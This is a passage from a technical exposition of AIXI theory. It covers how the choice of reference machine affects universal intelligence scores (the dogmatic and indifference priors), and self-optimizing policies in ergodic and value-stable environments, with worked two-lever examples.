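An example from Legg and Hutter's paper shows how much their measure of intelligence depends on the choice of reference machine. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player wins the note by answering yes and loses it by answering no. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player has learned to say yes, but this time the questioner will shoot the player for saying it. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because an agent should do what is most likely to succeed given what it knows, and Occam's razor makes the shooting unlikely. In their measure,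 the shooting is unlikely if an environment that includes it has a long program on the reference machine. On a different machine that program could be short, and a player who said no could then score higher.

### Two priors for the levers

The two-lever class shows the same dependence in numbers. The table gives each policy's score for two prior weights of "B good":

| Policy | Score with weight 0.05 | Score with weight 0.2 |
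|---|---|---|
| Always pull A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try B once, then keep the better lever | 0.4775 | 0.56 |
| Always pull B | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The two columns differ only in the weights, since the levers give the same rewards in both. Always pulling A is balanced Pareto optimal when the weight is 0.05, but trying B is when the weight is 0.2. An agent optimal for the first prior falls 0.06 short of the maximum under the second, and an agent optimal for the second falls 0.0225 short under the first.

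Hutter's bound applies within each column. When B has a weight of 0.2 of being good, an agent that always pulls A loses 0.5 relative to the trial if B is good, so by the bound it can gain at most $0.5\cdot 0.2/0.8=0.125$ if B is bad. It actually gains 0.05.

These differences are small because neither policy's value ever falls below 0.45. AIXI's class also contains environments in which a single action forfeits all later reward, and there changing the prior can move a policy's score across almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

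### A universal prior with most of its weight on one environment

Leike and Hutter obtain such changes by mixing. Take a universal mixture $\xi$ whose prior is lower semicomputable, and any environment $\rho$ in AIXI's class. For rational numbers $q>0$ and $q'\ge0$ with $q+q'\le1$, the combination

$$\xi'=q\,\xi+q'\rho$$

is again a universal mixture. Its prior multiplies every old weight by $q$ and then adds $q'$ to the weight of $\rho$. All the weights stay positive and their total stays at most 1, which is all that the definition of a universal prior requires. A universal prior can therefore put 99 per cent of its weight on any one environment in the class.

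Changing the reference machine has the same effect. Suppose a new machine checks whether a program begins with seven zeros. If it does, the new machine passes the rest of the program to the old machine. Otherwise, it runs $\rho$. The new machine is universal because it can run any program for the old machine once seven zeros are added to the front. But given a program of random bits, it runs $\rho$ with probability 127/128.

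With this lemma Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built on one universal prior can score almost nothing under another. Let $a_1$ be the first action of a $\xi$-optimal policy $\pi^*_\xi$. Define an environment $\nu$ that gives reward 0 forever if the first action is $a_1$, and reward 1 forever if it is anything else. For $\xi'=(1-\varepsilon)\nu+\varepsilon\xi$, the score of $\pi^*_\xi$ is

$$\Upsilon_{\xi'}(\pi^*_\xi)=(1-\varepsilon)\cdot0+\varepsilon V_\xi^{\pi^*_\xi}\le\varepsilon,$$

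while every policy with a different first action scores at least $1-\varepsilon$. This is their Corollary 14. The environment $\nu$ is of the same kind as those in the proof that every policy is Pareto optimal. In that proof it only had to exist, whereas here it also carries almost all of the prior weight.

For example, the lever agent with a prior weight of 0.2 for "B good" pulls B first. A third environment could give 0 forever after a first pull of B and 1 forever after a first pull of A. If it has weight 0.99 and the original two share the remaining 0.01, the agent's score falls from 0.56 to 0.0056, while always pulling A scores 0.995.

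### The dogmatic prior

In Corollary 14 the agent keeps its old prior and only the measure uses the new one. An AIXI built on the new prior would choose a different first action and score well. Leike and Hutter next replace the agent's own prior with what they call the dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI imitate a policy chosen in advance.

Let $\pi$ be any computable deterministic policy, $\xi$ any universal mixture and $\varepsilon$ any positive number. Their Theorem 7 states that there is a universal mixture $\xi'$ such that, after every history $h$ that $\pi$ can produce and for which $V_\xi^\pi(h)>\varepsilon$, the only $\xi'$-optimal action is the one that $\pi$ takes.

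The proof uses an environment $\nu$ that generates percepts exactly as $\xi$ does for as long as the agent acts as $\pi$ would. From the first deviation on, it gives reward 0 forever. This environment belongs to AIXI's class because $\xi$ is lower semicomputable and $\pi$ is computable. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to everything it observes, so Bayes' rule keeps their shares of the total weight at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$, however much the agent observes.

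Now compare the action $\alpha$ that $\pi$ takes after $h$ with any other action $\beta$. Following $\pi$ has the same value in $\nu$ as in $\xi$, while a deviation gets nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$:

$$V_{\xi'}^*(h\alpha)\ge V_\xi^\pi(h)>\varepsilon,\qquad V_{\xi'}^*(h\beta)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the punishing environment has about 99 per cent of the weight, so deviating from $\pi$ is worth at most $0.01/1.01$, or about 0.0099. AIXI therefore keeps following $\pi$ as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from doing so.

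Suppose that $\pi$ always pulls lever A, and that the original mixture of the two lever environments gives "B good" a weight of 0.99. An agent with that mixture as its prior would try B at once. After the dogmatic change, it values a first pull of B at less than 0.0099 and a pull of A at 0.5, so it pulls A forever. The agent with a weight of 0.05 for "B good" avoids B because B probably gives no reward, whereas the dogmatic agent avoids B because of the threat, however likely it is that B would otherwise give a reward of 1.

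The condition $V_\xi^\pi(h)>\varepsilon$ is also needed. Suppose $\pi$ always pulls B and the first pull pays 0. In the two-lever class, B is then certain to pay 0 forever, so following $\pi$ is worth nothing. Switching to A is worth about $0.0099\cdot0.5$, or 0.005, so the agent switches.

Leike and Hutter also apply their theorem on dogmatic priors to standard tasks. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets every third bit right earns an average of one third. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for this policy does no better, although guessing at random would get half the bits right. They note, however, that an agent that cares only about the next reward does succeed at sequence prediction. In Markov decision processes, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI in any loop with nonzero expected reward.

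### AIXI can imitate any computable policy

Theorem 7 applies only while the policy's expected future reward is high enough, but choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$ makes it apply for as many steps as one likes. By Corollary 8, for any computable policy $\pi$ and any margin, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's value is within that margin of $\pi$'s value in every environment.

Let $k$ be a number of steps after which the remaining discount weight is smaller than the margin. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a margin of 0.01, 44 steps are enough. There are finitely many histories of up to $k$ steps, and $\pi$ has a positive value in $\xi$ after each of them, because AIXI's class includes environments that still give reward from that point on. The smallest of these values is therefore positive. A dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon$ below this minimum makes AIXI copy $\pi$ for the first $k$ steps,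 and any later differences change the value by less than the margin.

This is why AIXI can imitate the policy of always pulling B, even though the two-lever agent stops pulling it after one reward of zero. In AIXI's class there is always some chance that B will start to give rewards later, so the value of pulling it never falls to zero.

Corollary 13 applies this to the intelligence score. A policy that minimises expected reward in $\xi$ has the lowest score under $\Upsilon_\xi$. That policy is not computable, but a program can score almost the same by storing the policy's actions for the first $k$ steps in a finite table and acting arbitrarily afterwards. By Corollary 8, an AIXI with a suitable prior imitates this program. So for every universal mixture $\xi$, there is a universal mixture $\xi'$ whose AIXI scores as close as one likes to the minimum under $\Upsilon_\xi$.

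Corollary 15 states that for every computable policy and any chosen margin, there is a universal prior under which the policy scores within that margin of the maximum. Under that prior, AIXI has the highest score and imitates the policy, so the policy's score is close to AIXI's. Leike and Hutter's example is a policy of doing nothing. Always pulling B is another, although no prior with positive weights on both lever environments makes it optimal in the two-lever class. The corollary is nearly the converse that statisticians have for admissible rules.

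### Agents with a finite lifetime

If the discount function gives no weight to anything after step $m$, every deterministic policy, computable or not, is exactly optimal for some universal prior (Corollary 9). Only finitely many histories matter, so a finite table can hold all the relevant actions. A dogmatic prior with a small enough $\varepsilon$ then makes the policy's action the only optimal one at each of the $m$ steps.

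In that result each policy needs its own prior. Leike and Hutter's Theorem 6 provides a single prior, the indifference prior, under which all policies are optimal at once. With two actions, written 0 and 1, the new reference machine reads the first $m$ bits of its program as a mask. Wherever the mask has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's action at that step for the other one. It then runs the rest of the program on the old machine with these altered actions. For actions $a$ and percepts $e$ over the $m$ steps, the mixture is

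$$\xi'(e\,\|\,a)=\sum_{s}\;\sum_{p:\,U(p,\,a\oplus s)\text{ begins with }e}2^{-m-|p|},$$

where $s$ runs over all masks, $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits, and $a\oplus s$ stands for the altered actions. Whatever $a$ is, the altered actions run through every possible sequence exactly once. The sum therefore does not depend on $a$, and the agent's actions have no influence on the rewards that it expects.

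With a lifetime of one step and a weight of 0.2 for "B good", lever A is worth 0.5 and lever B is worth 0.2 without a mask. With the mask, the first program bit works like a coin toss that decides whether the machine swaps the levers, so each lever is worth 0.35. With a longer lifetime, the agent may find out whether the machine swapped the levers at the first step, but this does not help it at the second step because there is a new coin toss.

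This prior depends on the agent's lifetime. If the lifetime increases but the machine stays the same, the theorem no longer applies, because the mask does not cover the extra steps.

### Are such machines unnatural?

An obvious objection is that nobody would choose a reference machine built to punish disobedience or scramble actions. Leike and Hutter also regard both machines as unnatural, and they suggest that their results could guide the search for a natural one. But it is difficult to find a criterion that excludes the bad machines without first assuming which machine is good.

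One candidate, which they take from Hutter's 2005 book, is the length of a compiler, the piece of program that lets one machine run another's programs. A natural machine should have a short compiler on a standard machine $U$, and one could also demand that $U$ have a short compiler on the new machine. Leike and Hutter give these upper bounds on the two lengths in bits:

| Prior | New machine on $U$ | $U$ on new machine |
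|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | $K(U)+K(m)+O(1)$ | $m$ |
| Dogmatic prior | $K(U)+K(\pi)+K(\varepsilon)+O(1)$ | $\lceil-\log_2\varepsilon\rceil$ |

The term $O(1)$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$, $\pi$ or $\varepsilon$. For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the second compiler for the indifference prior takes up to 1,000 bits, so a limit on compiler length could exclude that machine. The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude because its second compiler takes only 7 bits for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 20 for $\varepsilon=0.000001$. The first compiler is also short if the policy is as simple as "always pull A". Corollary 8 may require a much smaller $\varepsilon$ and so more bits, but 7 bits are enough to keep the lever agent away from B forever. The criterion also compares every machine with $U$, so it does not determine how to choose $U$.

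In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard machine by comparing all universal machines with one another. He started from the idea that unnatural machines should be hard to emulate. Suppose a machine prints a particular string of a million random bits when its program is 0, and passes every program that starts with 1 to an ordinary machine. It can emulate the ordinary machine with one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to emulate it. The difference is much smaller for the dogmatic machine if its policy is simple, because emulating it doesn't require storing a long random string.

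Müller turned the idea into a random walk. Each step feeds a random bit to the current machine, which then behaves like some other machine, and the walk moves to that one. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that bit. A stationary distribution, a set of long-run frequencies that further steps leave unchanged, could have served as weights for the machines, but Müller proved that this walk has none. He constructed an endless sequence of universal machines in which the walk passes from the $i$-th machine to the next with probability $1-2^{-i}$. A walk that starts at the first machine follows this sequence forever, never returning, with probability about 0.29.

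Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution, but none of these sets is uniquely natural, because Müller could turn each into an equally good one by relabelling the machines' outputs with a computable rule. He concluded that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, because objects can always be encoded as strings in more than one way. His theorems cover only his own procedure, so for other procedures the conclusion rests on the relabelling argument. The theorems also leave open whether some weaker condition could exclude dogmatic machines without singling out one natural machine.

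Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accepted that no universal machine is canonical, but held that AIXI would score high on any reference machine if agents could first train on sample environments. Training can undo a dogmatic prior. The punishing environment gives probability zero to any positive reward after a deviation, so a single such reward eliminates it. But the agent will not deviate on its own while the expected value of its policy exceeds $\varepsilon$, so a trainer would have to force it to. Even forced deviations fail against a prior designed to withstand the training. If the punishing environment ignores the agent's actions during the first $n$ steps and punishes only later deviations, $n$ steps of training do not reduce its weight.

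To test weaker agents in practice, Legg and Veness chose a machine based on BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and ran the agents in environments generated from random programs. They thought the choice of machine would matter, though perhaps not enough to make such a test useless. If a complex machine were used instead, they would want it to resemble the real world, so that common problems received more weight. That is a reasonable way to choose a test, but it relies on knowledge of the world that AIXI is supposed to do without.

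### Why prediction is less sensitive

The same change of machine does little harm to Solomonoff prediction. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (Hutter, 2001) shows that if a predictor that knows a computable distribution makes finitely many errors, so does Solomonoff's method. For a deterministic environment $\mu$, *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* bounds the number of errors by $K(\mu)$. Changing the reference machine increases $K(\mu)$ by at most the length of a compiler for the old machine on the new one, so a seven-bit compiler raises the bound by at most seven errors over an infinite sequence.

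A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. If a badly chosen prior makes the predictor nearly certain that the next symbol is 0, and a 1 appears, the hypotheses that ruled out a 1 lose all their weight. AIXI sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. With a dogmatic prior in favour of lever A, it never pulls B, so it never gets the observation that would correct its belief about B. If B is good, the agent loses half of the attainable reward at every step because of a prior that would cause a predictor to make at most seven extra errors.

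Prediction over a short period can also depend on the machine. Leike and Hutter point out that if the shortest program on a machine is longer than $m$ bits, the bound does not rule out errors in all of the first $m$ predictions. On a long enough sequence, however, a fixed number of extra errors becomes a negligible share of the predictions. They conclude that there can be no corresponding theorem for AIXI that limits the effect of changing the machine.

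## Self-optimizing policies and the classes in which AIXI's method succeeds

An agent can have the highest score under its own prior and still do badly in the true environment, if the prior gives that environment little weight. Hutter's 2002 paper also contains a criterion that doesn't depend on these weights. A policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments if its value converges to the optimal value in every environment in the class. Hutter took the term from adaptive control, the branch of engineering that controls systems whose properties are partly unknown.

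### Average reward over a long life

Consider first an agent that lives for $m$ steps and does not discount. Write $\bar V_{\nu,m}^{\pi}$ for the expected average reward of a policy $\pi$ in $\nu$ over those steps and $\bar V_{\nu,m}^{*}$ for the highest average that any policy can reach. A sequence of policies $\tilde\pi_1,\tilde\pi_2,\dots$, one for each lifetime, is self-optimizing in $\mathcal{M}$ if

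$$\bar V_{\nu,m}^{*}-\bar V_{\nu,m}^{\tilde\pi_m}\to 0\quad\text{as } m\to\infty,\ \text{for every }\nu\in\mathcal{M}.$$

By Hutter's Theorem 4, if any such sequence exists for a countable class, then the Bayes-optimal policies for that class form one too. It doesn't matter how the successful policies work or whether anyone knows them.

The proof starts from a lemma about value differences. For any policy $\tilde\pi$ and true environment $\mu$,

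$$w_\mu\big(V_\mu^*-V_\mu^{\pi^*_\xi}\big)\le\sum_\nu w_\nu\big(V_\nu^*-V_\nu^{\pi^*_\xi}\big)\le\sum_\nu w_\nu\big(V_\nu^*-V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}\big).$$

The first inequality holds because the left side is one term of the middle sum, and no term is negative since no policy exceeds the optimal value. The second holds because $\pi^*_\xi$ has the highest weighted sum of values, and so the lowest weighted sum of gaps. Dividing by $w_\mu$ bounds the Bayes-optimal policy's gap in the true environment by $1/w_\mu$ times the average gap of $\tilde\pi$ over the class.

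It remains to show that this average goes to zero if the gap goes to zero in each environment separately. This needs an argument when there are infinitely many environments, because some gaps may close much later than others. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, some finite list of environments leaves out at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the prior weight. No gap exceeds 1, so the environments off the list contribute at most $\varepsilon$ to the average. Because the list is finite, all the gaps on it are below $\varepsilon$ once the lifetime is long enough. The average is then at most $2\varepsilon$, so it goes to zero as the lifetime grows.

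In the two-lever example, a policy that tries B once and then keeps the better lever loses nothing if B is good and 0.5 in total reward if B is bad. Its average loss over $m$ steps goes to zero as $m$ grows, so the class has a self-optimizing policy. If an agent gives "B good" a weight of 0.05, the weighted loss of the trial is $0.95\cdot0.5=0.475$, and by the lemma the agent loses at most $0.475/0.05=9.5$ in total if B is good. The agent never tries B if its lifetime is below 19 steps and tries it at once if its lifetime is above 19. At exactly 19 steps the two options tie, and an agent that stays with A loses 9.5 if B is good, so the bound cannot be improved here.

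Hutter pointed out a weakness of Theorem 4. The theorem compares agents with different lifetimes, each of which plans for its full lifetime from the first step, so it does not describe a single agent that improves with age.

### Discounted value on every action history

Discounting removes the fixed lifetime. The condition now concerns the value from step $t$ onwards, after a history $h_{<t}$. A sequence $\tilde\pi_1,\tilde\pi_2,\dots$, this time with one policy for each starting step, is self-optimizing if

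$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t})-V_\nu^{\tilde\pi_t}(h_{<t})\to0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty,\ \text{for every }\nu\in\mathcal{M},$$

with probability one. The probability refers only to the percepts in the history, and the actions may be anything at all. Hutter's Theorem 7 is that the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi^*_\xi$ then also converges to the optimal value in the true environment.

The conclusion holds only for action histories that satisfy the condition. We need it to hold for the actions that $\pi^*_\xi$ itself takes, but these are hard to work out, so in practice we have to prove the condition for every sequence of past actions. For example, consider the lever agent with a weight of 0.05 and geometric discounting at 0.9. A pull of B shows which lever is better, so the agent acts optimally after any history that contains one. But its own history contains only pulls of A, and along that history its value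 stays 0.5 below the optimal value if B is good.

Leike calls the theorem "a source of great confusion", because its later statement in Hutter's 2005 book does not make clear how the histories arise. In Leike's version, the true environment $\mu$ and some policy $\pi$ generate them. If the gaps of $\tilde\pi_t$ in all environments $\nu$ go to zero on these histories, then $\pi^*_\xi$ becomes optimal on them too. When $\pi$ explores a great deal, the theorem describes how a Bayesian agent would act if it took over from $\pi$. When $\pi$ is $\pi^*_\xi$ itself, the result is convergence on the agent's own history, which Lattimore and Hutter call strong asymptotic optimality.

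The proof uses the same lemma, with updated weights:

$$V_\mu^*(h_{<t})-V_\mu^{\pi^*_\xi}(h_{<t})\le\frac{1}{w(\mu\mid h_{<t})}\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\big(V_\nu^*(h_{<t})-V_\nu^{\tilde\pi_t}(h_{<t})\big).$$

The new difficulty is the factor in front. If misleading percepts drove the weight of the true environment towards zero, the bound would be worthless. Hutter excludes this by looking at the ratio

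$$z_t=\frac{w_\mu}{w(\mu\mid h_{<t})}=\frac{\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\mu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}.$$

When $\mu$ generates the next percept, the expected next value of this ratio is

$$\sum_{e_t}\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\frac{\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}{\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}=\frac{\sum_{e_t}\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}{\mu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}\le z_t,$$

where the sums run over the percepts that $\mu$ allows. The ratio is never negative and its expected next value is never higher than its present one, like the capital of a gambler in a game that is fair or worse. Such a process is called a supermartingale, and by a theorem of the mathematician Joseph Doob it converges to a finite number with probability one. The weight $w(\mu\mid h_{<t})$ therefore stays above some positive number forever. A standard inequality also limits the bad luck: the ratio ever reaches 100 with a probability of at most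 1 per cent. If the true environment starts with a weight of 0.05, there is at most a 1 per cent chance that its weight ever falls to 0.0005.

The proof still has to show that the sum on the right goes to zero. Hutter refers to the argument with the finite list, which he stated for fixed weights. Here the weights change at every step, but the argument still works because environments off the list are unlikely to gain much weight later. Let $\eta$ be their combined prior weight. The prior-weighted sum of the probabilities they assign to the percepts, divided by the probability under $\mu$, is again a supermartingale, and it starts at $\eta$. With probability at least $1-\sqrt\eta$ it never exceeds $\sqrt\eta$, so their combined updated weight stays at most $\sqrt\eta/w_\mu$. A long enough list makes $\eta$, and therefore this bound, as small as required.

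### Ergodic Markov decision processes

Theorems 4 and 7 apply only to classes of environments that have a self-optimizing policy, so using them requires finding such a class. Hutter chose Markov decision processes, in which the latest observation is the state of the process. He calls a Markov decision process *ergodic* if, under at least one policy, the agent visits every state infinitely often with probability one. Other authors often require this of every policy. Hutter's weaker condition still ensures that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake.

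For an agent with lifetime $m$, Hutter sketches a policy that explores first and exploits afterwards. In the first $k_0$ steps the agent acts at random and counts how often each action in each state leads to each possible next state. These frequencies estimate the transition probabilities. For the rest of its lifetime the agent follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were correct.

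An agent that acts at random eventually visits every state. Let the process have $S$ states and $A$ actions, and let $T_{\min}$ be the smallest nonzero transition probability. Any state can be reached from any other in at most $S-1$ steps. At each step of the route, the agent picks the right action with probability $1/A$, and the right transition follows with probability at least $T_{\min}$. So the agent arrives within $S-1$ steps with probability at least $(T_{\min}/A)^{S-1}$. This bound may be tiny, but it does not depend on $k_0$, so the expected number of observations of each transition grows in proportion to $k_0$. The error of an estimated frequency shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the estimates are accurate to about $k_0^{-1/2}$, and the loss in average reward from acting on them is of the same order.

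The total gap in average reward is therefore at most about

$$\frac{k_0}{m}+c_\nu\,k_0^{-1/2},$$

where the first term is the share of life spent on exploration and the second is the cost of imperfect estimates. A longer exploration phase raises the first and lowers the second. They shrink at the same rate when $k_0/m=k_0^{-1/2}$, which gives $k_0=m^{2/3}$ and a gap of order $m^{-1/3}$. An agent that lives for a million steps would explore for 10,000 of them, one per cent of its life, and would know the transition probabilities to within roughly one per cent, apart from the constant.

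That is the first part of Theorem 8, and with Theorem 4 it gives Hutter's Corollary 1: the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimizing in every finite or countable class of ergodic Markov decision processes. The rate $m^{-1/3}$ carries over only if the class is finite, because the constant $c_\nu$ differs between processes and an infinite class may have no largest constant. The constant can also be very large. With ten states, two actions and a smallest transition probability of one half, the argument guarantees only one expected observation of a given transition in about ten million steps.

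There are uncountably many ergodic Markov decision processes, so no countable class contains them all. A countable class can, however, contain all those with rational transition probabilities, which come arbitrarily close to any other. Hutter expected the corollary to extend to the full continuous family under mild conditions. Legg and Hutter returned to the existence of self-optimizing policies in a technical report, *Ergodic MDPs Admit Self-Optimising Policies* (2004).

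### What a small prior weight costs

The factor $1/w_\mu$ does not affect whether the gap closes, but it can affect the time enormously. If some policy has a gap of at most $c\,m^{-1/3}$ in every environment of a class, the bound for the Bayes-optimal policy is $c\,m^{-1/3}/w_\mu$. To push this below $\varepsilon$, the lifetime must satisfy

$$m\ge\Big(\frac{c}{w_\mu\,\varepsilon}\Big)^3.$$

An environment with a 20-bit program receives a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, which raises the required lifetime by a factor of up to $2^{60}$, about $10^{18}$, compared with a weight of 1. A guarantee that would have started after 1,000 steps could then start only after $10^{21}$.

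This is an upper bound, and the agent may do much better. The cube comes from the slow rate $m^{-1/3}$. In the two-lever class, a single trial reveals which environment the agent is in, so the average loss shrinks like $1/m$ and the factor is only $2^{20}$. This factor does affect the agent's behaviour. Without discounting, an agent that gives "B good" a weight of $2^{-20}$ tries B only if its remaining lifetime is more than about a million steps.

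Even a cleverer agent cannot avoid such delays in general, as an example from Hutter's overview shows. One of $N$ possible actions always pays 1 and all the others pay 0. An agent that does not know the right action can only try the actions in some order, and for any order there is an environment in which it fails $N-1$ times. If the right action has no short description, $N$ is about $2^{K(\mu)}$. When $K(\mu)$ is 20 bits, the agent can fail about a million times, while Solomonoff's method of prediction makes about 20 errors. Hutter concluded that bounds for acting agents have to use some property of the environment other than its complexity. He saw one way to make the exponential bound useful. Once the history contains most of the information about $\mu$, the remaining complexity is small, so the bound is small too.

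### Why the effective horizon must grow

For discounted value, Theorem 8 also requires $\gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k\to1$, which makes the effective horizon grow without limit. The self-optimizing policy $\tilde\pi_t$ in Hutter's proof ignores the history before step $t$, explores at random for $\Delta$ steps, and then exploits what it has learned. Because it ignores that history, its gap does not depend on earlier actions, which is how Hutter meets the requirement about arbitrary action histories. Nobody could follow all the policies $\tilde\pi_t$ in turn, since each starts exploring afresh, but the theorem uses them only for comparison.

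The exploration costs at most the share of the remaining discount weight that falls on those $\Delta$ steps, which is $1-\Gamma_{t+\Delta}/\Gamma_t$. For $\gamma_k=1/(k(k+1))$ this is $\Delta/(t+\Delta)$. Ten steps of exploration then cost at most the following:

| Exploration starts at | Geometric discounting, $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma_k=1/(k(k+1))$ |
|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 65% | 9.1% |
| Step 1,000 | 65% | 1.0% |
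| Step 10,000 | 65% | 0.1% |

In the right-hand column the loss goes to zero, and $\Delta$ can increase slowly with $t$, so the estimates become exact in the limit. Under geometric discounting, ten steps always carry the same share of the remaining discount weight, however old the agent is.

The two-lever class therefore admits no self-optimizing policy under geometric discounting. After a history of nothing but A, a self-optimizing policy would need a value close to 1 if B is good and close to 0.5 if B is bad. With $\gamma=0.9$, every policy's values $x$ (if B is good) and $y$ (if B is bad) satisfy $x+10y\le5.5$, as shown in the discussion of Pareto optimality, but values of 1 and 0.5 would give 6. The agent with a prior weight of 0.05, which never tries B, does not contradict Theorem 7, because this class does not meet the theorem's condition.

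Now give the same agent the discount function $1/(k(k+1))$. Suppose that it pulls A until step $T$ and then tries B. Compared with pulling A forever, it gains 0.5 on all the weight from step $T$ on if B is good, and loses 0.5 on the weight of a single step if B is bad. Since $\Gamma_T=1/T$, the expected gain is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{0.05}{T}-\frac{0.95}{T(T+1)}\right)=\frac{0.025\,(T-18)}{T(T+1)}.$$

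The gain is negative before step 18, zero at step 18 and positive afterwards. It is largest at $T=36$ and $T=37$, where $(T-18)/(T(T+1))$ equals 1/74, so the Bayes-optimal agent tries B at one of those steps. Trying B is better than never trying it from step 19 onward, but the agent waits because the weight of a single step is still falling quickly compared with the weight of all later steps, so waiting reduces the loss from the trial.

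If the prior weight on "B good" is $p$, the first step at which trying B is optimal is the smallest $T\ge1$ with $T\ge 2/p-4$. This is step 196 for $p=0.01$ and step 1,999,996 for $p=10^{-6}$. Every agent with a positive weight on "B good" therefore tries B eventually, whereas under geometric discounting an agent whose weight is below the threshold never does.

Hutter noted that earlier Bayesian treatments had used either a fixed lifetime or geometric discounting, neither of which yields a single self-optimizing agent. As far as he knew, the result for a growing horizon was new even for bandits. Making the horizon infinite from the start doesn't solve the problem. In his overview, Hutter describes an agent that can earn $l$ days of holiday by working $\sqrt l$ consecutive days, and only holidays give reward. With 110 days to live, it works for 10 and rests for 100. An immortal agent that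 doesn't discount can always make its holiday longer by working another day, so it works forever and never gets any reward. Weights with a finite sum prevent this, because endless work then has value 0 and any holiday has a positive value.

### Heaven and hell

No policy is self-optimizing in AIXI's class, which contains every computable environment. The counterexample, which goes back to Hutter's 2000 report, is the pair of environments from the opening section. In each, one first action leads to reward 1 forever ("heaven") and the other to reward 0 forever ("hell"), with the roles of the actions swapped between the two environments. A policy that chooses heaven with probability $q$ in one environment chooses it with probability $1-q$ in the other, so its expected average rewards are $q$ and $1-q$. The optimal average is 1 in both, so the policy's two gaps from the optimum add up to 1 for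 every lifetime and cannot both go to zero. Both environments are Markov decision processes, but they are not ergodic, since the agent cannot leave hell.

For discounted value, the example must be changed so that the agent can put the decision off. In the original, the agent is in heaven or hell after the first step, where all policies get the same reward, so every policy is trivially optimal from then on. Instead, let lever A give reward 0.5, and let the first pull of B lead to reward 1 forever in one environment and to reward 0 forever in the other. After any number of pulls of A, the optimal values are 1 and 0.5. If $D$ is the expected share of the remaining discount weight that passes before the policy first pulls B, the policy's values are $1-D/2$ and $D/2$. These add up to 1 and the optimal values add up to 1.5, so the gaps sum to 0.5 however often A has been pulled. A growing horizon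 does not help this time, because the first pull of B fixes all later rewards.

The theorems therefore do not apply to AIXI's class in either sense, because their one condition fails. Hutter did not count this against AIXI, because he argued that one cannot blame the Bayes-optimal policy for failing at a task that no policy can solve.

### Environments that forgive

Many classes of environments lie between ergodic Markov decision processes and the class of all computable environments. Hutter's 2002 paper lists several that admit self-optimizing policies, including classification tasks, repeated games, prediction problems and certain processes with hidden states. The most general result is from Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*. They allow the next percept to depend on the whole history and ask to what extent an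 environment must let an agent recover from its mistakes. They measure success by the average reward in the limit of an infinite life.

An environment is *recoverable* if, after any finite sequence of actions, some policy can still reach the best long-run average reward, at least in the sense of coming arbitrarily close to it again and again. This excludes hell, but learning also requires that recovery can be fast. An agent may take $k$ arbitrary actions before it learns what the environment is. The environment is *value-stable* if this agent can from then on keep up with one that has acted optimally from the beginning, except for a loss that becomes negligible relative to $k$ as $k$ grows. The formal definition also allows for small random deviations, whose probability must shrink fast enough and must not depend on the history.

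In one of their examples, an agent stands before an endless row of slot machines and can play the current machine, move up by one, or move down. Only the first machine pays. If moving down returns the agent to the first machine, it can undo a long excursion in one step. If moving down takes the agent back only one machine, it needs $k$ steps to undo an excursion of $k$ steps. This second version is recoverable but not value-stable.

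Ryabko and Hutter prove that every countable class of value-stable environments admits a self-optimizing policy. When the environments are deterministic, the agent lists them and acts optimally for the first one consistent with its history. From time to time it tests another environment in which it could earn a higher average reward, by acting as if that environment were the true one. If the predicted reward does not appear, the agent removes that environment from the list. A test may leave the agent in a bad position, but value-stability ensures that the reward lost while recovering is small compared with the time already elapsed, so the tests do not lower the long-run average.

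The class of value-stable environments includes all ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, and some environments that no model with finitely many hidden states can describe. The weaker condition of recoverability gives a weaker guarantee, that there is a policy whose average reward comes arbitrarily close to the optimum infinitely often but may drop in between.

They also tested how far the condition could be relaxed. Scaled to rewards between 0 and 1, their counterexample again has two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. In the base environment, B always gives 0. In the others, B starts to give 1 once the agent has pulled B more times in a row than it has pulled A in total, provided it has pulled A more than a set number of times. That number differs between environments. An agent that wants to find out whether B will ever give 1 must repeatedly spend as long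 on B as it has ever spent on A. If B always gives 0, the agent's average reward falls to 0.25 or below each time and never settles at 0.5. Recovering from $k$ lost steps takes about $k$ steps here, and no self-optimizing policy exists. If the base environment is removed from the class, a self-optimizing policy exists again, although none of the remaining environments is value-stable, so the condition is sufficient but not strictly necessary.

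Countability also matters, because an uncountable class of value-stable environments may have no self-optimizing policy. In the class of all deterministic binary sequences that an agent might have to predict, each environment is value-stable, since an agent that knows the sequence can start predicting correctly at any time. But every deterministic policy errs at every step on some sequence in the class.

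For environments with traps, Ryabko and Hutter guarantee only the average reward that an agent can still attain after the worst possible start, which is 0 in the heaven-or-hell pair.

### The agent for a class is not AIXI

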